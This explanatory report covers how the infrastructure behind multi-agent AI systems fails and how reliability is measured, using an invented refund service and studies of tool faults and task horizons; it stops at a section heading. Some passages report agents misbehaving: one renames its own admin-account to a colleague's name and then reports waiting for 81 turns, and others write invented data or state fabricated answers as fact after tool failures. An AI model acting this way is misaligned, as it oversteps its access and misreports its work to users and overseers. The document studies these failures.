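# How the infrastructure behind autonomous AI agents breaks in real use, and how it is tested

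## What agent infrastructure is and how it fails

An autonomous agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. The model only produces text, so to look up an order, write to another agent or move money, it depends on ordinary software: connections to tools, message channels, shared databases, saved progress, permissions and monitors. This software is the agent's infrastructure, and it can fail while the model works well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a hypothetical maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action, although no single part seems to have broken. The focus here is on accidental failures like this one, and attacks are included only when an incident involves both.

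The running example is an invented refund service. Customers of an online shop write in to get money back, and four agents handle each case. The intake agent reads the message and opens a ticket. The records agent looks up the order, the delivery and the shop's refund rules. The payment agent asks an outside payment provider to send the money, and the checking agent compares the payment with the ticket and closes the case. All four read and write one ticket database. A step is one cycle of model output, action and result. A case takes about 40 steps, which together make up a run. In one case, a customer bought two lamps at 40 euros each and one arrived broken, so the right outcome is a single refund of 40 euros.

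### The parts, in the order a request meets them

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is everything the model receives for one call, including its instructions, the history of the run, and the latest tool result. The output is either a final answer or a request for an action. The model keeps no memory of the run between calls, so it can't use a detail that is no longer in the context.

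The harness is the software that builds this context, carries out the action and feeds the result back. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop of one harness. The harness first loads the instructions and the list of tools, then assembles the context, calls the model and checks whether the output is a final answer or a tool request. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the history and compresses the history if it has outgrown a set limit. Then the cycle starts again.

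A harness can cause a failure that looks like an agent's mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrating agent and four specialists. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a call and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators who labeled the logs had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of these 25 runs, mostly the web-browsing agent. The count comes from a plain text search, so it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the logs.

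A tool call is a structured request an agent makes to read or change something outside itself. The records agent sends an order number to the shop's order system and gets an order record back. Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A client inside the harness sends the tool's name and arguments to a server, which returns a result or an error.

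When several agents share a task, an orchestrator, which may be a fixed program or another agent, divides the work and collects the results. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a lead agent that receives a user's question and creates subagents to search in parallel. Each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits to its task. When the lead agent gave only short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

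In a handoff, one agent passes a task, result or piece of evidence to another. The system's layout is the pattern of which agents pass messages to which. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, identify four points where a message can be damaged. In the refund service, these would be the customer's case sent to the intake agent, the instruction to the payment agent, the receipt from the payment provider, and the order record and receipt sent together to the checking agent. Damage to the last message is a problem because the checking agent has only that message to judge the case by, unless it also looks in the database.

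That database is shared state, meaning data that several agents can read and change. Each agent reads whatever the last writer left there.

A checkpoint is saved progress that lets an interrupted run resume. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs every event in a run and stores the log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. The company's earlier design put the log, the harness and the agent's working environment in one container, a package of software that runs in isolation from the rest of the machine. If the container failed, the whole session was lost.

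Permissions allow an agent's proposed action, hold it for approval or block it. A sandbox is the closed environment in which the agent's actions run. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the sandbox sets the boundary that the system can enforce, while permissions determine what the agent may do inside it without asking. Either can fail while the other works. For example, a sandbox can correctly confine the payment agent to the payment provider but won't stop it from refunding any amount if a permission rule allows that.

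Monitors receive the record of what the agents did and pass alarms to people. They can tell two failures apart only if the failures look different in the record. In the single-container design, Anthropic engineers watched sessions through one stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find out more, an engineer had to open the container, but it often held customers' data, so in effect the company could not debug the system.

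### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms for describing how systems fail. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of the error.

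Suppose the owner of the shop's order system switches its prices from euros to cents without telling anyone. This unannounced change is the fault. The records agent reads "4000" for the broken lamp and writes 4,000 euros in the ticket, which now contains an error. If the payment agent sends 4,000 euros, the service has failed. But if the payment provider refuses any refund larger than the original payment, and the agent then finds and corrects the amount, the error never becomes a failure.

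A system delivers correct service when it does what it is meant to do, which may differ from what its specification covers. Avižienis and colleagues count a gap in the specification as a fault too. If the shop never wrote a rule for orders that arrive half broken, the agents can follow every rule and still refund the wrong amount.

When one component fails, its failure is an external fault for the component that relies on it. The order system's wrong price, for example, is a failure of the order system and an external fault for the records agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to tool calls and uses two others from older literature. One is between timing faults, where the answer comes too late or never, and content faults, where the answer is wrong or unusable, such as a false price or a reply in the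 wrong format.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone repairs it, as when the shop's access key for the payment provider has expired. A transient fault, such as a dropped connection, goes away without repair. An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts, as when an order system returns incomplete records whenever it is busy. The three can look alike to an agent, which sees only the reply to its current call. Retrying fixes a dropped connection but not an expired key. It may seem to work with the busy order system, only for the fault to return an hour later.

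A failure is silent when it produces no signal that a person or monitor acts on. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure without a warning "unsignaled" and use "silent" only for a service that delivers nothing at all, so "silent" has different meanings in the two literatures.

### Brittleness

A system is brittle if a small departure from expected conditions causes a large loss of performance. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) argues that performance drops quickly or collapses once events push a system past the range of disturbances it can handle. He also argues that systems are usually more brittle than their owners realize, because the people working in them anticipate trouble and adapt to make up for what the system can't handle. For example, a clerk who sees a refund of 4,000 euros for a lamp stops and asks about it. If an agent takes over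 her work, this undocumented check may be lost.

There have been attempts to put a number on it. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh (1999), in *Brittle System Analysis*, borrow from materials science and divide a system's performance within its tolerance ("hardness") by its performance outside it ("ductility"). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn the ratio over and apply it to agents. They run a set of tasks under normal conditions to get an accuracy A₀, then run the same tasks under a disturbance to get A₁. The robustness score is

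R = min(A₁ / A₀, 1).

The disturbance may be a tool that times out, or a change that doesn't affect meaning, such as reordered fields, a different date format or a renamed parameter. If the refund service handles 90 of 100 test cases correctly, but only 45 after the order system starts listing the same fields in a different order, it scores 45/90, or 0.5.

That service is brittle, because the reply still held the same information. But the score doesn't account for the size of the disturbance. A fall from 90 to 45 during a day-long outage at the payment provider would also score 0.5, though few people would call the service brittle for that. A poor service can even get a perfect 1 if it settles 10 cases in 100 whatever happens. The score measures brittleness only when the tester keeps the disturbance small, says what it was, and reports the normal accuracy alongside it.

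### Damaged messages that still make sense

Distributed software, meaning programs on different machines that work together over a network, has long had to deal with lost, late and garbled messages. These programs mostly exchange structured records, and their protocols catch much of the damage. For example, the receiver rejects a message if its checksum does not match or a required field is missing. But agents often pass instructions and evidence to each other in free text. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fault can then change the task and still leave a message that the receiver can process.

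Suppose the payment agent should receive "Refund order 7315: one of two lamps broken, 40 euros", but only "Refund order 7315" gets through. That is still a complete instruction, so the agent looks up the order, finds a payment of 80 euros and refunds all of it. The network reports no error because the shortened message passes its checks. A required amount field would have caught the missing amount, but a format check can't verify whether 40 or 80 is correct.

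Wang and colleagues add that agents change other classic problems. Because the model writes each request afresh, a second attempt may differ from the first, and a safeguard that detects duplicates by comparing requests may miss it. A stored note can be false even when it is intact. Restoring an agent's saved state does not reverse a payment that has already gone out. Ordinary distributed systems share this problem, but agent frameworks often keep no record of which external actions have already been taken.

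An agent can continue for many turns while sending messages that are well formed but mistaken. In one reported run, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository and its account still had the wrong name.

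The same loose reading can also help an agent cope when a tool fails. Anthropic found that telling the agent about the failure and letting it adapt works surprisingly well, where a rigid program would have stopped. The company still combines this with fixed safeguards such as retry rules and regular checkpoints.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration usually runs one case at a time, on data that nobody else is using, with tools known to be working. Deployment removes these conditions. For example, Avižienis and colleagues describe faults that appear only when load passes a certain level and the timing between components becomes marginal. These faults are very hard to reproduce. A machine with enough memory for one refund case may also run out when running thirty at once.

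In deployment, people also use the data that agents work on. For example, a clerk may edit a ticket while the agents are working on it. Public collections of failed runs are a poor guide to this situation. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 such runs, mostly question answering and programming in sandboxes, and none had changed a shared or third-party system.

Interfaces also change, and there is more evidence about this. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analyzed 385 faults sampled from 13,602 bug reports and fixes in 40 public agent projects. They traced 28.0 percent to data whose format did not match what the receiving component expected, and 21.9 percent to changes in outside software that the project relied on. These are shares of what developers reported and don't measure how often agents fail. Iannillo and colleagues note that public bug reports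 over-represent persistent faults that developers can reproduce. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares 1,196 failure episodes from 229 projects with the failures in the research literature, but cannot show whether the differences come from the failures themselves or from what each source makes visible.

Deployed agents are routinely restarted, which rarely happens in demonstrations. In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built on LangGraph, a popular agent framework. From the systems' code and deployment files, they predicted that 37.4 percent of the 265 that had to keep saved state would lose it when the process restarts, and 41.5 percent when the platform replaces the container. When they triggered such events on 12 of the systems, 14 of 16 predicted failures occurred. Often the cause is a mismatch between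 two products that each behave as documented. For example, LangGraph's production server allows running work up to 180 seconds to finish after a stop signal, but Docker, a common container platform, kills the process after ten seconds by default.

Such mismatches are a reason to study live systems, even if the studies are less rigorous. *Agent Mesh* (2026), which draws on incidents in a running deployment, argues that some classes of failure appear only at deployment scale. It also acknowledges that the system was changing for other reasons during the study, so its before-and-after figures cannot count as measured effects.

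Long runs give these failures more time to occur. Anthropic reports that its agents may be at any point in their work when it releases an update, and new code can break a run that began under the old code. A long history also outgrows the context, so the harness must compress or drop part of it. It is hard to know which details later steps will need, and one like "one of two lamps" is easy to lose. Many teams have avoided the problem by keeping runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners, found that 68 percent of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. The refund service takes forty steps, and a small error in any of them can carry forward into later ones.

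## How small error rates add up over many steps

Suppose each step of a refund case goes right with probability p, whatever happens in the other steps, and one wrong step spoils the case. A case with n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If the agents get 99 steps in 100 right, a 40-step case succeeds with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, so about a third of customers get a wrong outcome. To get 99 percent of these cases right, the agents could make only about one error in 4,000 steps.

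The shop can also catch errors after they happen, though this doesn't reduce the number the agents make. Let q be the error rate per step and d the share of errors that the shop finds and repairs in time. Each step then leaves a lasting error with probability q(1 − d). If q is 1 percent and d is 90 percent, that probability is one in a thousand, and a 40-step case succeeds with probability 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96 percent.

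This calculation assumes that a check never spoils a correct step and that the checking agent is no more likely to miss the errors the other agents tend to make. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave a misleading result. If the checking agent misreads a refund rule in the same way as the payment agent, it will approve the wrong payment. If shared errors like this lower its catch rate from 90 to 50 percent, the share of cases that succeed falls to 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82 percent.

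### When steps and cases differ

Real steps differ in difficulty, so the success rate of a run is the product of many different numbers. Suppose 39 of the 40 steps succeed 99.9 percent of the time, and one step, working out what a half-broken order is worth, succeeds only 63.9 percent of the time. The average is still 99 percent per step, but only 61 percent of runs succeed. If the shop raised that step to the level of the others, 96 percent of runs would succeed.

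Differences between cases have the opposite effect. Suppose steps succeed 99.9 percent of the time in nine cases out of ten and 90.9 percent in the tenth, harder case. The average is again 99 percent, but 87 percent of cases succeed, because most of the errors fall in a few cases that would fail anyway. The shop therefore can't use the average success rate per step to work out how many customers get the right refund.

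Published averages also need careful interpretation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a success rate of 42 percent over 8 steps and 24 percent over 100. If every step succeeded with probability 0.61, only 2 percent of runs would complete 8 steps, so the projections are probably averages over settings with very different success rates.

### Whether the failure rate stays constant

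Much of the evidence on longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its testers first record how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's success from that time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

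Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. He assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work if it has got that far. A task of length t then succeeds with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, which acts as a half-life. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The horizon at any other success rate p follows:

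T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, is about a third of its 50 percent horizon. The 90 percent horizon is about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

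But a good fit is weak evidence for this mechanism. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both Ord's curve and METR's to results on mathematical problems. The two curves gave similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Based on this evidence, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Agents would then do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Work that needs high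 reliability would therefore be limited to much shorter tasks. If κ is 0.7, the 99 percent horizon is about 1/420 of the 50 percent horizon.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't support the conclusion about declining failure rates. If half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant hazard, agents will complete short tasks of both kinds, but nearly all the long tasks they complete will be easy. The combined curve therefore flattens as if the hazard fell during each task, even though it stays constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that many such curves are equally compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task.

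The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Zhao compared a model's performance on the same steps in tasks of different lengths. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of small calculations, each of which needed the previous result. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Across 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a follow-up experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent at the end of a short task and 13.4 percent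 in the middle of a long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the increase in error rate on longer tasks for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to its level on short tasks.

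These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the effect may be larger or smaller in agents. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports that failure rates rise during long agent runs, with a collapse in as few as 16 steps in one setting. If the success rate per step falls as runs get longer, a company that tests its agents on ten-step cases will overestimate how well they handle forty-step cases.

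### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate from single runs doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task. Two measures do, in different ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

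For a set of tasks, testers average these values over the tasks.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 50 percent of runs. Agent A always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, so its pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) and pass^5 (success in all five) are both 50 percent. Agent B solves each task half the time, so its pass@5 is 97 percent and its pass^5 is 3 percent. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds could learn which cases agent A fails and send those to a clerk, but it couldn't do this with agent B, which can fail on any case. Agent B is better where someone can easily recognize a correct result and discard the rest, as with drafts of a computer program. The shop can't do that with refunds, because each one takes effect when the agent issues it.

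Real agents fall between these extremes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older result from τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service. GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single runs, but when each task was run eight times, it succeeded every time on only 25 percent of tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2 percent.

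An agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is shorter when success requires several runs in a row to succeed. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría (2026), which found that the horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when all four of four runs had to succeed. If the chance of failure per minute were constant and tasks were equally hard, it would be four times shorter, because four one-hour runs carry the same risk as one four-hour run.

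Repeated runs may also share conditions that affect their results, such as stored data or the wording of a prompt. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is then at least as high as the kth power of the average success rate, and proposes using the gap between the two to test for hidden dependence. Five successful runs in one afternoon are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than five spread over several months in which the prompt, the data and the server load changed.

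### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used repeated runs and other tests to produce twelve measures of reliability, which they group into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of the same task agree in outcome, actions and cost | Outcome: average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains under tool faults, changed formats or reworded instructions | min(A₁ / A₀, 1) |
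| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence c matches the result y (1 for success, 0 for failure) | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | 1 − (violation rate × average severity) |

Here p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Agent A has an outcome consistency of 1. Agent B's true value is 0, but with only five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, because the share of successes in so few runs varies by chance around one half. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The group reports safety separately, because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

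The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The group left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the group set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero. It also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of tool replies, and injected tool faults with a probability of 20 percent. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

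Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and smaller models often matched or exceeded larger ones. Across runs, agents chose similar kinds of actions but in a different order. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

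Predictability partly improved, as recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But a shop that wants to route doubtful cases to a clerk needs confidence to be higher for successes than for failures, and that separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The newest models broke the fewest rules. Across all models, the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, the same mistake as paying 80 euros for one broken lamp.

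Twenty-six customer service tasks are a small sample, and each test used only one harness, so another harness could give different results. Agents may have scored high under tool faults partly because the faults were mild. Running agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### How far agents get at higher success rates

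METR's measurements suggest much faster progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours at 50 percent success. METR needed new, harder tasks to measure this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on the earlier tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

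The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. Zhao's fits to an earlier METR dataset of 228 tasks imply that, for nine of the ten leading models, the 80 percent horizon was at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. If the same ratio holds for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, it reaches 80 percent success only on tasks shorter than seven hours.

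METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. To estimate one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, Ord's original formula would give a 99 percent horizon of about 23 minutes, and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7 would give less than 4 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations that depend heavily on the choice of curve.

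METR's main tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the result. The November update added tasks that require judgment, and agents did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

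Figures from inside AI companies are lower too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates METR's chart to an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which puts those horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

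Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's own November figure for public models is 27 hours at only 50 percent success. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible for anyone, as Naam acknowledges. Even so, a few minutes is far below the several hours that METR's tests suggest.

### Whether capability brings reliability

METR and the Princeton group seem to disagree about how much more reliable better models are. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton find that reliability has barely kept up as models have improved.

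Reliability means different things in the half-life model and the Princeton measures. Under the half-life model, an agent whose horizon grows from 1 hour to 27 hours fails 27 times less often per hour of human work, which is a large gain in p, the per-step success rate in pⁿ. The Princeton measures are meant to separate reliability from accuracy. They show whether the agent can repeat its successes, whether it still succeeds when the wording changes, and whether its confidence helps identify its failures. An agent can take on much longer tasks without becoming more predictable on tasks it only sometimes completes.

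Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, so separate reliability measures are unnecessary. They accept this for a perfect model, which always succeeds and can always be certain. Their formula for outcome consistency shows how close to perfect a model must be for the objection to hold. If an agent's average accuracy, a, is at least one half, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 99 percent accuracy the minimum is 0.96, which leaves little variation to measure. At 90 percent it is 0.64, so two equally accurate agents can still differ a great deal. One may fail on the same tenth of cases every time, and a shop can identify those cases and give them to a clerk. The other may have a one-in-ten chance of failing on any case.

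## When tools return errors, wrong values or nothing

The records agent in the refund service needs to look up order 7315, the one with the two lamps. The harness passes the agent's request to the MCP server for the shop's order system, and the reply comes back the same way. A fault can occur at any point on this route.

When a tool returns an error or a wrong value, the model's request may have been wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, lists wrong argument names, values and types among the common errors, along with calls to tools that don't exist. Models also tend to make up a plausible value when the user has left out a required one. A server can reject a misspelled argument, but if a customer gives no order number and the model invents a valid one, the server returns somebody else's order.

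### What agents do with each kind of fault

**Explicit errors.** A server that can't carry out a request normally returns an error message, which the harness passes to the model as text. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes errors by the response they need. A "service unavailable" error may clear, so the agent should repeat the call if repeating it is safe. If the error is about an empty argument, the agent should correct the request. If the server denies access, the agent should stop and tell the user.

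Models often misjudge whether to retry a failed call. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's reply, as errors usually do, five of the six open models that Woo and colleagues first tested repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. In another test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. The agent sent an average of 7.7 requests with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with the larger Qwen3-32B. It then wrote a results file with invented data in two of six runs with the smaller model and three of six with the larger one. When the harness's model server added a message that retrying would not help, the agent reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs.

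**Delays and missing replies.** While a tool is slow, the harness waits and the model does nothing. Unless the harness records the waiting time, a late reply looks like any other. If no reply comes, a harness without a time limit waits forever, and the model gets no chance to react. A time limit turns the silence into an explicit error, but doesn't show whether the server carried out the request. This hardly matters for a lookup, but retrying a refund could pay the customer twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry only if the server guarantees that a repeat has no second effect, or if there is proof that the first request did nothing.

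**Wrong types and changed schemas.** A schema defines the agreed fields in a reply and their types. The order system might return the text "forty" where a number belongs, or rename "price" to "unit_price". A harness that checks replies against the schema can reject both. Without that check, the model often makes sense of the reply anyway, which helps if a field was only renamed but is dangerous if its meaning also changed. Shah and colleagues traced half of the faults they sampled to mismatched formats and changed dependencies, and found that wrong times typically came from faulty date conversions. An error like that could close a customer's refund period a day early.

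Agents seem most likely to state a wrong answer as fact when a tool returns incomplete data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs with tool faults. Depending on the agent, 6 to 26 percent of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The share rose to as much as 38 percent when tools returned partial data, but when a tool flatly denied the request, the agent usually admitted failure. In the runs that ended with a wrong answer, the agent typically accepted the faulty data when it first appeared and based its answer on it.

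**False values in a valid format.** If the order system returns 80 euros for a 40-euro lamp, the harness receives a correctly formatted reply and the model has no error to react to. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines such faults in 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. In the paper's tests, an agent without safeguards gave wrong answers 74 percent of the time. Attaching a warning to the suspicious result barely lowered that rate, because the agent usually answered anyway.

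### An experiment with mostly permanent faults

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between the harness and the MCP servers and damages tool calls on purpose. To find a realistic mix of faults, they collected bug reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public MCP server projects. A language model classified 57,240 of these threads, and two researchers independently labeled a sample of 117 to check the classifications. About three quarters of the threads described no failure. The team based its mix of faults on the 13,824 that described a failure of a clear type and duration.

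| Fault | What MCP-Injector does | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words or numbers in the reply | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Changes the reply to the wrong type | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds before replying | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes single characters in about 8% of words | 1.4% |

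Permanent faults made up 91.3 percent of the mix, intermittent faults 8.0 percent and transient faults 0.75 percent. Because public bug reports over-represent persistent faults, Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often each type occurs in use.

The injector made permanent faults even more dominant than they were in the mix. It drew a fault at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to every tool. As a result, 99.5 percent of the 1,905 faults that occurred were permanent, and an agent that switched tools usually found the new one broken too.

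The full experiment had 1,350 runs. The researchers gave 25 tasks to two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three agent frameworks and under three conditions: with a direct connection to the tools, through the injector with faults switched off, and through the injector with faults switched on. The researchers ran each combination three times with different random seeds. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

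Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23, although 88 to 97 percent of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework. Among the runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57 percent, so most of the drop came from worse answers rather than unfinished runs.

Reasoning logs from one framework help explain why. It was the only framework that recorded the model's reasoning at every planning step, and the researchers read samples from its runs with the larger model. The model typically attributed the failure to the format of its own request, then repeated the call with a small change or moved to a similar tool. It did not work out whether the fault was permanent in any of the samples. These repeated attempts can be expensive because providers usually bill by the token, a small piece of text. In one run, the smaller model made 52 tool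 calls and used 107,849 tokens.

Some agents answered without any evidence from tools. One converted a list of units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Agents gave 27 such answers in the 450 runs with faults, but also 21 in the runs through the idle injector and 16 in those with a direct connection, so faults were not the main cause. Answering from memory may well work for unit conversions, but not for data the model has never seen, such as the price of the lamps in order 7315.

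The larger model did not cope better with faults than the smaller one. Both kept about the same share of their fault-free scores, although the 95 percent confidence interval allows a modest difference either way. With faults, the larger model finished 91.1 percent of its runs and the smaller one 95.6 percent, but about half of that gap was already there without faults. The larger model's fault-free answers were also hardly better, scoring 8.37 against 8.13, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a much more capable model would cope better. The larger model met more faults per run and wrote longer outputs within the same context limit. Either could have hurt its results, but the researchers did not test these explanations.

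Differences between the frameworks are also uncertain. Agents in LangChain, a widely used framework, lost 4.3 points under faults. The loss was larger than LangChain's by 0.9 points in the framework that came with the test tasks, MCP-Bench, and by 0.8 points in OpenAI's Agents SDK. The interval around the extra loss almost reaches zero for MCP-Bench and includes zero for OpenAI's SDK.

Agents behaved differently after a failed call depending on the framework. MCP-Bench plans a new list of calls in every round, and its agents switched to a different tool after 68 percent of failures. Agents stopped using tools and wrote an answer after 44 percent of failures in LangChain and 49 percent in the OpenAI framework. But MCP-Bench agents made far more calls and met 8.6 faults per run, compared with about two in the other frameworks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of error handling from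 the effect of meeting more faults.

### Why the Princeton agents lost so little

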